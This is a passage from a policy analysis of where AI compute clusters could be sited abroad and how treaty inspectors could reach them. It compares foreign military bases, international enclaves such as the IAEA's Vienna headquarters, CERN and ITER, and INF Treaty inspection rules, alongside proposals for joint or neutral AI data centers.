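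Guantánamo and the Cyprus areas give the visiting state far more power, but a commercial data center would break their terms. The Guantánamo lease bans commercial enterprises outright, and Appendix O discourages them unless they serve military needs. On Diego Garcia, Mauritius keeps the right to regulate commercial activities unrelated to the base, including electronic communications services, but can use it only after going through a joint commission in which each government has a veto. A cloud company there would apparently need the support of both governments. A cluster for the British armed forces could comply with all the British terms, but rivals would most want to inspect that kind of cluster.

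### When the host orders everyone out

Governments have often told the United States to close its bases. France asked for the removal of foreign forces in March 1966, and they had gone by the deadline of April 1, 1967. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on the Subic Bay naval base by 12 votes to 11 in September 1991, and the last American forces left fourteen months later. In July 2005, Uzbekistan gave American forces 180 days to leave. Niger revoked its agreement with immediate effect in March 2024, and American troops had left by mid-September, leaving behind a drone base that had cost about $110 million.

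American troops could have held most of these bases for a while, but the United States did not try. A base is of little use in a country whose government wants it gone, because supplies, local workers and overflights all depend on that government. Legal notice periods mattered less than one might expect. Niger ignored its notice period, and the departure still took six months.

Six months would be plenty of time for a chip owner to fly its servers out. But France and Niger mainly wanted the Americans to leave and had little use for their equipment. A government that seizes $3 billion of chips may want the chips themselves, and it would send the staff home the same day. The nearest precedent is Iran. During the 1979 revolution, the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests, and its technicians had to leave equipment behind.

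Of these arrangements, Guantánamo has resisted eviction best, even though Britain has stronger legal title to its bases in Cyprus. Guantánamo has survived because the lease has no end date, the United States controls the perimeter and the sea, and it was willing to stay against Cuba's wishes. When Fidel Castro cut off the base's water in February 1964, the US Navy brought water in by ship and then built a desalination plant that also generated electricity. The base has not needed Cuban utilities since.

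A host can also restrict a base without closing it. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their airspace on the way to Libya, and in 2003 Turkey's parliament voted against letting American troops invade Iraq from the north. What a host can restrict depends on the base's legal form. Xinhua's *Cypriot president reiterates call for withdrawal of British bases* (2026) reports that Cyprus lets allies use its own military facilities for humanitarian work but not for offensive operations, while in the British base areas it can only make requests. In September, President Nikos Christodoulides told the British prime minister to give Cyprus's relations with its neighbors "serious consideration" when using the bases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides tells Burnham to give Republic of Cyprus ‘serious consideration’* (2026).

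### What a data center lacks

A foreign base differs from a data center in that soldiers guard it. The troops in France and Niger did not stop the host from ending the arrangement, but they did make it impossible to seize the base quickly and quietly. Japan could likewise put a platoon in the Norwegian data hall, so that anyone who took the chips would have to overpower Japanese soldiers. But soldiers would also make the building look like a military target, and a neutral host might then be unable to let them stay in wartime.

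Electricity is probably the bigger problem. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey cut the outside power to Incirlik air base, from which American aircraft were bombing Islamic State, and the base ran on generators for nearly a week. An air base can operate that way, but a cluster drawing 100 megawatts would burn roughly 600,000 liters of diesel a day, or twenty tanker trucks, delivered on roads the host controls. To be as independent of its host as Guantánamo is, the cluster would need a power station inside the fence and its own port for the fuel. Most sites couldn't meet those requirements, and generating power on site would remove the main reason for going abroad, which is usually the host's cheap and plentiful electricity.

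American troops in Germany or the UAE also help protect the host country, which gives its government a reason to tolerate them. A data center that serves customers elsewhere brings its host rent, some tax and a few hundred jobs, but no protection. If the host's threats make the service unreliable, those customers will move to another provider long before any tribunal meets, so a host can damage a data center's business just by seeming unpredictable.

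Compute looks easier to host than a foreign base in one way, because the owner does not need to hold the land against the host's will. Diego Garcia is valuable for its location, and no other island would do as well. Chips work equally well in Norway and in Canada, and they wear out in about five years, so a 99-year lease would outlast about twenty generations of them. Their owner needs a year or two of dependable hosting and the right to take them home.

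### Letting inspectors in

The legal arrangements that best exclude the host state also prevent it from admitting anyone else. Cuba is sovereign over Guantánamo, but only the United States can admit visitors to the base. UN human rights experts declined an invitation to the prison there in 2005 because they could not interview detainees in private, and no such expert visited until 2023, twenty-one years after the prison opened.

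The host country also has a say over an ordinary allied base. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required Soviet inspections at American bases in Western Europe, so the United States signed a separate agreement with the five host countries to allow them. Soviet officers then inspected Greenham Common in England. A host with that much authority can help inspectors get in or refuse to admit them. If a declared facility in Norway were under a status-of-forces agreement and its owner barred inspectors, Norway could still send in police or cut the power at its substation. If the site were leased on terms like Guantánamo's, Norway would have no legal right to do so, and no means either if the owner generated its own power.

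The weakest form is therefore the best for verification, at least where the host can be trusted to support the agreement. Where it cannot, an inspectorate could have the same right over a compute site that the United States has under the Diego Garcia treaty. Although it is not a party, the United States may raise issues in the joint commission and send a representative to its meetings. An inspectorate would need stronger rules, though, because the commission can act only when both governments agree, and the arbitrators cannot make either side disclose anything it wants to withhold.

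### Why hosts resist the strongest forms

Most of the strongest legal titles to foreign bases date from a time when the host could not refuse. According to the US National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, the Cubans reluctantly accepted the amendment that set the terms for the Guantánamo lease and virtually made their country an American protectorate. Britain detached the Chagos Islands from Mauritius before granting it independence and removed the whole population to make way for a base. The International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that the detachment had been unlawful. The British government now argues that such rulings threaten the base and that a lease would secure it. In that case, leasing a site with the host's consent may be safer than holding full sovereignty without it.

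Cyprus has a similar complaint. Its president, Christodoulides, calls the British bases a "colonial remnant" and wants them gone. Britain's defence secretary, Alistair Carns, answers that a transfer of sovereignty "is not even an option" (Cyprus Mail, *Christodoulides*, 2026). A renegotiation would also have to involve Greece, Turkey and both Cypriot communities (Stokes, *Cyprus' president calls for ‘frank discussion’ on future of ‘colonial’ UK bases*).

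A host also bears risks it cannot control. On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, a drone hit the British airfield at Akrotiri. It did little damage, but Cypriot officials complained that Britain had not warned the thousand or so people living nearby. In September, villagers protested against British plans for as many as 68 new antennae and complained that nobody had consulted them (Cyprus Mail, *Akrotiri villagers protest planned new British listening antennae*, 2026). Residents beside a foreign compute site would have the same grievance if it became a target, and they would have no local officials to vote out if their government did not control the land.

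Ukraine leased port facilities in Sevastopol to Russia's Black Sea Fleet under a 1997 agreement, and in 2014 Russian forces based there helped seize all of Crimea. A data center staffed by technicians does not pose this danger, which is an argument for keeping foreign soldiers out of such facilities.

In 2025 Mauritius accepted strong foreign powers over Diego Garcia in a deal that would give it recognized sovereignty over islands Britain has held since 1814. It would also receive £165 million a year for three years and £120 million a year after that, with inflation adjustments from the fourteenth year, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Hands Sovereignty Over Diego Garcia and Chagos Islands to Mauritius*. Norway already has full authority over any land where it might host a cluster, so under the same terms it would only lose some of that authority, and the rent would have to make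 up for the loss. A rent of £120 million a year, or about $160 million, would add roughly a quarter to the $600 million a year that the owner must spend on replacing the chips.

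## Sites run by an international body

The leases that best keep a host state out leave a single foreign state in charge, and a rival has no more reason to trust that state abroad than at home. An international enclave instead gives authority to a body that several states set up together.

An enclave also differs from hosting by a neutral state, where the host provides the land and the law while someone else owns and runs the machines. Suppose the Norwegian cluster became an enclave under an agency with forty member governments. The agency would employ the engineers, hold the passwords and decide what work the chips did. Japan would have a seat on the agency's council instead of a company it could give orders to. Norway would still be sovereign over the land, but its officials could enter only on agreed terms.

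No international body runs a site for AI chips. But governments have long hosted international organizations, and their host agreements cover most of the legal questions that a compute enclave would raise.

### Headquarters agreements in Vienna and New York

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organization and the country where it is based. Austria signed one with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1957, and the text is in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959).

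Austrian law applies inside the agency's premises, and Austrian courts can hear cases about what happens there. But the agency may make regulations that override conflicting Austrian laws, except reasonable fire and sanitary rules. If Austria thinks a regulation exceeds this power, the regulation still applies until arbitrators decide. A compute agency with the same power could write its own security rules without waiting for the host's parliament.

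Austrian officials may not enter the agency's site on duty without the director general's consent. Austrian police guard the boundary and come inside if the director general asks. Austrian courts cannot try staff for anything they do in their official capacity, and senior staff have the same immunities as diplomats. The agency must waive an immunity that obstructs justice if it can do so without harming its interests. A technician who stole a drive containing a trained model would almost certainly be tried in an Austrian court, since theft is not an official act.

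Other clauses would also suit a data center. The agency may import and export equipment free of duties and restrictions, so Austrian customs could not hold its chips in the country. Austria cannot end the agreement alone. The agreement lapses only if both sides consent or the agency moves its headquarters abroad. The agency may also build technical facilities "of any type". It runs laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, under a separate agreement that the IAEA board approved in 1982. Scientists there analyze samples that nuclear inspectors bring back.

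The clauses on electricity would be harder to copy. In a shortage, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of its own essential agencies, and it may charge no more than the lowest comparable government rate. Those terms are easy to grant to an office, which uses little electricity, but a cluster drawing 100 megawatts uses as much as more than 200,000 European homes. Few governments would give it the same priority as hospitals in a winter shortage.

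Austria has also promised to issue visas promptly and without charge, and it can expel staff only for abusing their right of residence. The United States made similar promises to the United Nations in 1947. Its officials may not impede members' representatives on their way to the UN, whatever the relations between the governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1947 Accord Between U.S., U.N* (1988). In 1988 Washington refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused one to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video instead. The United States claims a right to keep out people who threaten its security, but the UN has long disputed that the agreement contains one.

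If the host country refused visas to one member's engineers, that member would have nobody inside the data center while its rivals still did. The data center could not move abroad for a few days, as an assembly can move to Geneva, and replacing a failed chip requires someone on site. The best protection would be for the host to approve a list of staff from every member in advance and give them permits lasting several years.

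Host countries have reasons to treat international organizations well. These organizations support 19,000 jobs in Austria and add €1.35 billion a year to its economy, according to Vindobona's *Headquarters Agreement*. They can also leave, though not always by choice. KAICIID, a Saudi-backed center for dialogue between religions, moved from Vienna to Lisbon two years after Austria's parliament called for its closure.

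### CERN's two hosts

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, straddles the border between France and Switzerland near Geneva. The two governments divided authority over the site in the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965). Each country's law applies on its own side, and its officials normally act only there. In an emergency, police investigating a crime on their own side may make an arrest on the other. They must then hand the suspect over to the local police, who can hold the person for 48 hours while the first country requests extradition.

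A contractor's staff at CERN may work on both sides of the French-Swiss border in one day, so France, Switzerland and CERN agreed to apply the labor law of the country where most of the work is likely to take place. According to a French National Assembly bill, CERN must determine which country that is before it invites bids. Immunity can also cover people who do not work at CERN. In a ruling summarized in vLex's *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case*, a Swiss court suspended collection of court fees from a senior official's wife until CERN decided whether to waive her immunity.

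France and Switzerland kept more power over security at CERN than Austria did at the IAEA's headquarters. Austria must agree with the IAEA on any security measures that affect the headquarters agreement, while France and Switzerland may each take whatever measures they judge necessary on their own side of the border. But neither CERN host can lawfully close the whole site. CERN normally takes its electricity from the French grid and keeps a smaller Swiss connection in reserve. A compute enclave on a border, with a full connection to each host's grid, would keep running unless both hosts cut it off. This would be useful only if the two hosts were unlikely to act together, but countries that distrust each other rarely want to share a site.

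### ITER and the host's inspectors

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor being built at Cadarache in southern France, is a closer parallel because its members include rivals. The members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. France belongs only through the EU, so it signed its own headquarters agreement with the organization in 2007, according to ITER.

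The site is inviolable and its staff have immunities, but the organization must obey French rules on nuclear safety, radiation and the environment, so French inspectors have a right to enter. The text published by the French Senate provides for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, some unannounced. Visits that the organization requests, or that follow an anomaly, do not count toward the limit.

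Setting a minimum number of host inspections solves the problem with Estonia's data embassy, where the host cannot check what the machines are doing, because the organization cannot shut the host out. A maximum stops the host from using inspections to harass the organization. A compute treaty could give an outside inspectorate the same guarantee of access.

Safety rules are the host state's strongest lawful means of pressure. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER begin the next stage of assembling its reactor, partly because of concerns about radiation shielding. The regulator seems to have had good technical reasons, but a host that wanted to delay a compute enclave could raise similar concerns about its backup generators or cooling water.

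ITER's members also had to agree on where to build the reactor. Europe and Japan both wanted it, and the choice was deadlocked for about a year and a half. According to EU Monitor, the June 2005 settlement gave Europe the site. Japan got European support for a Japanese director general, as well as joint research projects on its territory, to which each side would contribute €339 million. A compute agency could make a similar bargain by giving one government the facility and another the director's post.

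ITER's construction record is less encouraging. CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement* gives an expected opening date of 2016, and the organization now plans to begin research in 2034. Much of the delay comes from building a machine that nobody has built before from parts supplied by different members. A data center is far simpler, but if an international body shared out construction contracts in the same way, delays could easily use up half of its chips' five-year working life.

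### What the AI proposals specify

The best-known proposals for shared AI projects differ most over who would be in charge.

Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to check that regulation, an agreement restricting advanced chips to countries that pass the check, and a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Only the partnership would run computing clusters, which would be in the United States. The American national security services would handle physical security and cybersecurity and vet the staff.

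Belfield considers having the members vote by consensus, by simple majority, or with extra votes for larger contributors, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all three risk deadlock or a decision against Washington, and he expects the US government to decide by itself after consulting the others. Allies could object or leave, and their departure would hurt because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the chips. The risk of espionage would keep China out. The partnership would therefore be a national facility with foreign investors rather than an international enclave.

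In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments direct their AI investment to the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally.

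The argument for a joint laboratory is that a model can be copied at almost no cost, so both governments could have the best one and neither would gain a decisive advantage from it. A promise to share models would not be credible, because either side could develop a better one in secret. A joint laboratory that stayed ahead of everyone else would leave little to gain from a secret program. The argument is weakest in assuming that the laboratory would stay ahead. Each government would be tempted to keep its best researchers and some of its chips at home, and checking for that would require the same declarations and inspections as any other agreement.

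The equal split would also be expensive for the United States. If the United States has 75 percent of the world's compute and China has 15 percent, splitting all the AI chips in both countries equally would require the United States to give up about 5 million H100-equivalents, worth some $160 billion at 2025 prices.

Harack and colleagues propose a smaller facility, a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third state or an international institution would control it, and both the inspected state and the inspecting state would monitor it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both of those states agreed. The facility would mainly test whether computations followed the rules, without revealing either state's secrets to the other. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory of every machine if someone attacked the site.

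| Proposal | Who would decide | Who could join | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | The US government, after consultation | US allies and companies | The United States |
| Goldstein and Salib's laboratory | The US and China, with no voting rule given | The US and China | None given |
| Harack and colleagues' data center | The two sides jointly, under a neutral controller | Any states with an agreement to verify | Preferably a neutral state, none named |

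Location would matter less for Goldstein and Salib's laboratory than for the verification center. Once each government has a copy of the model, the other government would lose the training cluster but still have the model if the host seized the laboratory. The verification center's location could decide whether states sign at all, because each would be sending its most sensitive data there.

Harack and colleagues think that construction could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to the security problems. They believe that no civilian AI data center could currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Inspection by two sides would make a center even harder to secure.

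### Whether pooling spreads compute

The main argument for pooling is that it would stop one government from holding most of the world's frontier compute. That depends on how much compute states pool and where they put it. The table starts from an American share of 75 percent and assumes that every state contributes the same fraction of its chips.

| Fraction of chips pooled | Left to the United States | In the pool | Left to everyone else | On American soil, if the pool is there too |
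|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| One tenth | 67.5% | 10% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| One third | 50% | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| One half | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

A pool in a neutral country would cut the American share to half only if every state gave up a third of its chips. The same pool on American soil would raise the share in American custody to 83 percent. Belfield's partnership would therefore probably increase concentration, at least as measured by custody of the chips, the measure most relevant to a breakout.

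A pool of one third of the world's compute would have about 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Replacing them every five years would cost some $36 billion a year at 2025 prices, about twenty times CERN's budget. Governments have never given an international scientific body close to that much. Replacing a cluster of 100,000 chips on the same schedule would cost $600 million a year, which is within the range of existing institutions' budgets, but one such cluster holds only about 0.6 percent of the world's compute.

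Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move compute to neutral territory gradually and in step with each other, starting with a small amount. Any state that left the agreement would lose what it had put in. This is a better argument for pooling than the claim about concentration, because even a modest contribution gives a state more to lose by leaving.

### Guards

An enclave's outer guards usually work for the host country. In New York the UN has its own armed officers inside the compound, but the city's police control the streets around it. A compute agency could recruit guards from several member states to protect the inside and leave the perimeter to the host.

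Guards from different countries would prevent a quiet seizure and give engineers time to wipe the models, but they could not hold the building against an army. In May 1967 Egypt withdrew its consent to a UN force of several thousand soldiers that had stood between it and Israel for ten years. The secretary-general ordered the force to leave, and war broke out less than three weeks later. Legal immunity would not keep out an armed group either. In August 2025 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, forced their way into UN premises, detained at least eleven staff and seized UN property.

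### Money and votes

An international body may also end up serving whoever pays for it. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, persuaded other members to dismiss its director general, José Bustani. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

Voting rules can limit this influence. At CERN, Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, like every other member. The United States would be unlikely to contribute most of the chips on those terms. If votes were instead proportional to contributions, and every state contributed the same fraction of its compute, the United States would have three-quarters of the votes. Requiring a double majority, of both members and contributed compute, would prevent it from deciding alone. It could still block decisions,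 much as it can at the IMF, where the most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes and the United States has about 16.5 percent.

Voting rules would not protect the body from outside pressure by a government. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, to which it does not belong. The Associated Press reported that he then lost access to his Microsoft email, although Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. A compute agency would depend on American chips far more than the court depends on American software, so its founding treaty would need a US promise to keep supplying it, like the one foreign owners would want for their declared facilities.

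### One site or several

A single large site would be an obvious target for attack and a valuable prize for the host. The agency could instead divide its chips among several countries, as the American plan of 1946 would have done with nuclear plants. Harack and colleagues add that having several sites would prevent any one host from winning concessions by threatening to shut its site down.

Belfield prefers one location because training across distant sites is slower, harder to secure and harder to monitor. He cites an experiment in which distributed training of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Methods may have improved since then. In any case, splitting the chips between sites would barely hinder an agency that only does verification or runs finished models, so such an agency should have several sites.

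### The body itself

Belfield concedes that his partnership would concentrate power further, reducing the number of frontier projects in the West from perhaps four to perhaps one. An international agency would also concentrate power. If it held a third of the world's compute, it could perform a training run of 10^28 operations in about 41 days at half speed. Its staff would have immunity, its archives would be closed to national courts, and no electorate could remove its director.

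The usual safeguards are fixed terms for directors, outside audits and a narrow mandate. The host country's ability to cut off electricity is another, since a forbidden training run by the agency would need weeks of power. This leverage makes owners nervous about foreign hosts, but it would be useful here, provided the host was independent of whoever controlled the agency.

An agency large enough to offset American compute would still be dangerous if someone captured it, but one small enough to be safe would barely change the distribution of compute. The smaller agency is probably the better choice, at least until governments have seen how such an agency behaves.

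### The hard cases

Suppose Norwegian soldiers seize the forty-member enclave in Norway. On terms like Austria's, the agency could demand arbitration, but appointing the tribunal's chair alone could take more than six months. Norway would have wronged forty governments instead of only Japan, so more governments would have grounds to retaliate. But each would have lost less. If they shared the $3 billion in chips equally, each would have lost $75 million, and a government might not damage its relations with Norway over that. The agency would therefore need an agreed penalty that applied automatically.

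The second case, in which an owner bars the inspectors, can hardly arise in its usual form because the agency's own employees run the machines. But a member that wanted to break out could recall its citizens, stop paying or demand its chips back. ITER's founding agreement could serve as a model here, since it bars the host from withdrawing and lets other members withdraw only after ten years, while still owing their share of the construction costs. If the agency owned the chips, a departing member would leave without them. However, the enclave would not restrict chips that the member had kept at home, and a government planning a breakout would use those.

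If the agency's members went to war with each other, it might not survive as a working institution. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, but ITER kept Russia as a full member and continued to receive Russian parts. A fusion reactor has no immediate military use, so ITER's members could keep working together. If China and the United States were at war, each would probably wipe its data from a shared cluster on the first day.

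If a neighbor invaded the host, the enclave would have one advantage over a foreign-owned site, because the agency's director could decide to wipe the models without waiting for the host and the owner to agree. The chips would be harder to save because the servers are too heavy to move quickly. An invader that belonged to the agency would have contributed to the cluster, so it would lose a little by bombing the site and gain the other members' chips by capturing it.

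## How inspectors get into a site

An international agency that ran its own data center would have staff in the building every day. Under the other arrangements, inspectors would need consent to enter, and their access would depend on who can give or withdraw it.

### Whose consent an inspector needs

A single government controls inspectors' access to a national facility. It issues their visas, clears their aircraft to land and commands the guards, so it can stop a visit at any of these points. A treaty can make such a refusal unlawful without giving anyone else the means to get the inspectors in.

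Inspecting a hosted facility requires the consent of two governments. If inspectors want to visit the Japanese company's chips in Norway, Norway has to admit them to the country, and Japan has to make its company admit them to the building. Either government can refuse, but Norway can override Japan's refusal as long as Norwegian law governs the site in the ordinary way, because its police can open a locked door. Japan cannot get an inspector past Norwegian border control. If the site were inviolable, like Estonia's server room in Luxembourg, Norwegian police could not enter without Japan's consent.

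In an enclave, the agency's own engineers would already be inside, though they and their replacements would need visas from the host. But the agency would be checking itself, so its members would probably want outside inspectors as well. Those inspectors would need the director's permission and visas from the host, unless the founding treaty gave them a standing right of entry like the one French safety inspectors have at ITER.

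### Soviet inspectors at American bases

The best precedent for a visit that needs two governments' consent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), under which Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Moscow wanted a multilateral treaty that would also bind West Germany, but Washington insisted on a bilateral one. The five host countries were therefore not parties to the treaty and had to consent separately.

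The United States signed its agreement with the host countries on December 11, 1987, three days after the INF Treaty. The text is in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991). The hosts consented in advance, for thirteen years, to the inspections the treaty allowed, and the agreement has no withdrawal clause. In return, the United States promised not to accept changes to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts without their consent.

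The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for inspections at its bases abroad, so it would have had to answer for it if Belgium had turned a Soviet team away. According to a bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, Belgium also made its own commitment to the Soviet Union in an exchange of notes in February 1988. The Soviet Union therefore had promises from both governments that could have kept its inspectors out of a Belgian base.

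The rules for short-notice visits gave every step a time limit.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Moscow announces that a team is coming | At least 16 hours before it lands |
| The host approves the flight | Within 90 minutes of hearing that Moscow has filed the flight plan |
| The team names the base it wants to visit | 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| The Americans stop missiles and launchers from leaving that base | Within an hour of the naming |
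| The team reaches the base | Within 9 hours of the naming |
| The team inspects | Up to 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agree |

A team moving as fast as possible could reach the gate about 29 hours after announcing its trip, even if its escorts took all nine hours to bring it there. Base staff would have at most nine hours' warning that the inspectors were coming to their site. The host government might learn which base it was only an hour before the team left the airport.

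The same limits applied in the Soviet Union, and they worked from the first day. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), the American body that ran the visits, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team landed in Moscow on the morning of July 1, 1988. After the compulsory four-hour wait, Kelley named a missile base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia as the site to inspect. His hosts took the team there by plane and bus, and the inspection began at 4:01 the next morning and lasted about eight hours. Soviet teams made their first visits in Western Europe on July 4, to Wüschheim and Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany.

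In those first two months, Soviet inspectors made 31 visits to check the Americans' declared numbers. About a dozen of these were probably in Western European host countries. Richter does not give a separate total for them, but the original list of sites had nine American missile bases and three support facilities there. After the two months, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Visits to watch the destruction of missiles and the closing of bases did not count toward this total.

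The hosts kept some control over who came. Each side could list no more than 200 inspectors for visits. A host had 15 days to object to a name, and could do so only if the person had committed a crime in the host country or the United States, or if either country had expelled them. It then had to issue visas valid for at least two years, so it could not delay a particular visit by holding up a visa. The United States could decline a proposed inspector without giving one of those reasons.

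Hosts could also add their own officials to the American escort, choose the route from the airport and examine the inspectors' equipment together with the Americans. Items unrelated to the inspection stayed at the airport until the team left. Under the protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors' equipment was kept between visits in tamper-proof containers, in a store that neither side could open alone.

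These duties took staff and money. Each host had to keep a communication channel open around the clock and have escorts available at short notice. Richter reports that the hosts' armed forces and defense and foreign ministries set up new units for the work.

### Immunity

Soviet inspectors in Western Europe had much of the legal protection that diplomats have. The host country could not arrest them, detain them, try them in its criminal courts, or search their papers or aircraft. Their equipment entered duty-free. After they went home, they remained immune for what they had done as part of the job. If an inspector's immunity would obstruct justice, Moscow could waive it, but only expressly.

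A host that suspected an inspector of spying could have that person removed from the list through the Americans. If Moscow refused to withdraw the inspector, the host could stop recognizing their immunity. This seems a fair balance for inspectors who stay a day or two at a time and never leave their escorts.

An enclave's staff would be harder to give the same protection. Under terms like the IAEA's in Vienna, most would be immune only for official acts, so the host's police could arrest an engineer over a real or invented traffic accident or bar fight. Yet few hosts would let several hundred foreign engineers live in the country for years with immunity for ordinary crimes. One compromise would be to give full immunity to a small inspection team and immunity only for official acts to everyone else.

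Article X of the MIRI draft, which covers information and inspections, includes detailed protections for whistleblowers but gives inspectors no immunity. Under national custody, the inspected government also commands the police, so an inspector without immunity could be arrested for taking notes.

### How far the missile precedent stretches

The five hosts were allies of the inspected state, and their governments supported the treaty. A neutral host would have less reason to admit inspectors if doing so offended a powerful owner, and perhaps less reason to protect the owner's secrets. The task was also finite, since both sides had destroyed the missiles by June 1991. For the next ten years, the short-notice visits mostly confirmed that no missiles had returned. Data centers would still be full of chips, and their hosts might have to admit inspectors for decades.

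The largest difference is that Soviet inspectors visited the hosts' territory but did not live there. The treaty's permanent monitors, up to 30 on each side, worked only in the two parties' countries, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They had inviolable living quarters, their own power supply and direct telephone lines to their embassy. They could travel up to 50 kilometers from the factory for leisure, with permission and usually an escort.

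Under the INF Treaty, no ally had to accept a permanent Soviet team on its soil. Norway would have to accept a resident foreign team if a treaty required inspectors to stay beside the Japanese company's chips, as Scher and colleagues expect in the early years of the treaty they propose. An agreement could borrow the host's advance consent from the INF rules for European bases and the living arrangements for inspectors from Votkinsk. Nobody has tried that combination for missiles, and a small host might object to thirty resident officers from a great power.

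### Twelve hours from an airport

The MIRI draft requires facilities to be open to physical inspection, and gives a location within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights as an example. Negotiators could remove the 12-hour limit without removing the requirement.

The 12-hour clause would exclude very few places. At 80 kilometers an hour, inspectors could drive 960 kilometers in that time, so the clause would mainly rule out sites with no road or with deliberately difficult access. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* is looser, requiring that inspectors be able to reach any inspection area within 24 hours from at least one entry point. That is reasonable for a treaty whose inspectors might have to search a desert, but data centers need roads and heavy power lines, so they should be easier to reach.

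The clause covers where a site is located but not whether inspectors are allowed in. Inspectors who land in Oslo still need a visa, and they can't reach a site two hours away if border police hold them at the airport. The INF Treaty's deadline was more useful because it started running when the inspection team named the base, and the inspected country had to get the team there before it expired. A compute treaty could copy this by making the host and the owner jointly responsible for getting inspectors from the runway to the server hall.

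The draft has a separate rule for visits to suspected sites, which it calls challenge inspections. Any member can ask for one. Once the Executive Council agrees, the state where the site stands must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search whatever leaves it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

For a hosted facility, this rule places the duty on Norway, not Japan. But the inspectors also need the approval of "the Party being inspected", which could mean either the host or the owner. If it means the owner, Japan could delay a visit by objecting to one inspector after another.

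In the day before inspectors arrive, the Norwegian cluster could do about four times as much training as the draft permits. Faster visits would shorten that delay only slightly, so for large sites the right to station inspectors permanently matters more than speed of entry.

### Who did the inspecting under past treaties

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) sorts a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, concluded between 1959 and 2015, by who supplied the inspectors. Inspectors could come from the member states, a new organization created by the treaty, or an existing organization.

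In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95 percent of the mechanisms, and an organization supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, organizations supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent. These percentages are consistent with 61 two-state mechanisms and 38 others, which would make the 4.9 percent only three mechanisms. The direction of the difference is clear enough, but its size is uncertain. Treaties with several mechanisms also count more than those with one.

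Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. The published figures don't test the second reason, because they cover what treaties provided for, not how governments reacted to inspection reports. It is still plausible, since an American report on a Chinese data center would convince few people in China or in third countries such as Brazil.

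Neutral inspectors may also be easier to admit. A host that would hesitate to let Chinese officers into an American company's building might accept staff of an agency it belongs to. This would not help much if the owner fears espionage, because the agency's staff would include the rival's citizens.

Satellites can observe a site without anyone's consent, and past treaties protected them by forbidding members to interfere with each other's monitoring or hide things from it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two states. They think such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. They seem to have overlooked Article IV of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as using similar language. That treaty has 187 signatories but is not in force. The draft by Scher and colleagues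 applies both bans to every member. A neutral host country would be bound only if it joined.

Organizations used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This equipment requires the host's consent only once, at installation, and no visas afterward. The host can still disconnect it, as Iran did with 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022.

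The Uppsala researchers also want abnormal readings from the chips to trigger inspections automatically because, they argue, governments seldom demand a challenge inspection of a state with a powerful patron. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. This problem is worse in the MIRI draft, which requires the United States and China to both agree to each inspection. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make an accusation, but the state being inspected would still have to let the inspectors in.

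An inspectorate also has to recruit enough inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. The US agency that carried out inspections under the INF Treaty had about 200 experts and linguists and $120 million a year to inspect some 130 Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspection teams. A treaty covering thousands of data centers could grant broad entry rights but have an inspectorate too small to use them.

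### The arrangements compared

| | National facility | Hosted facility | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
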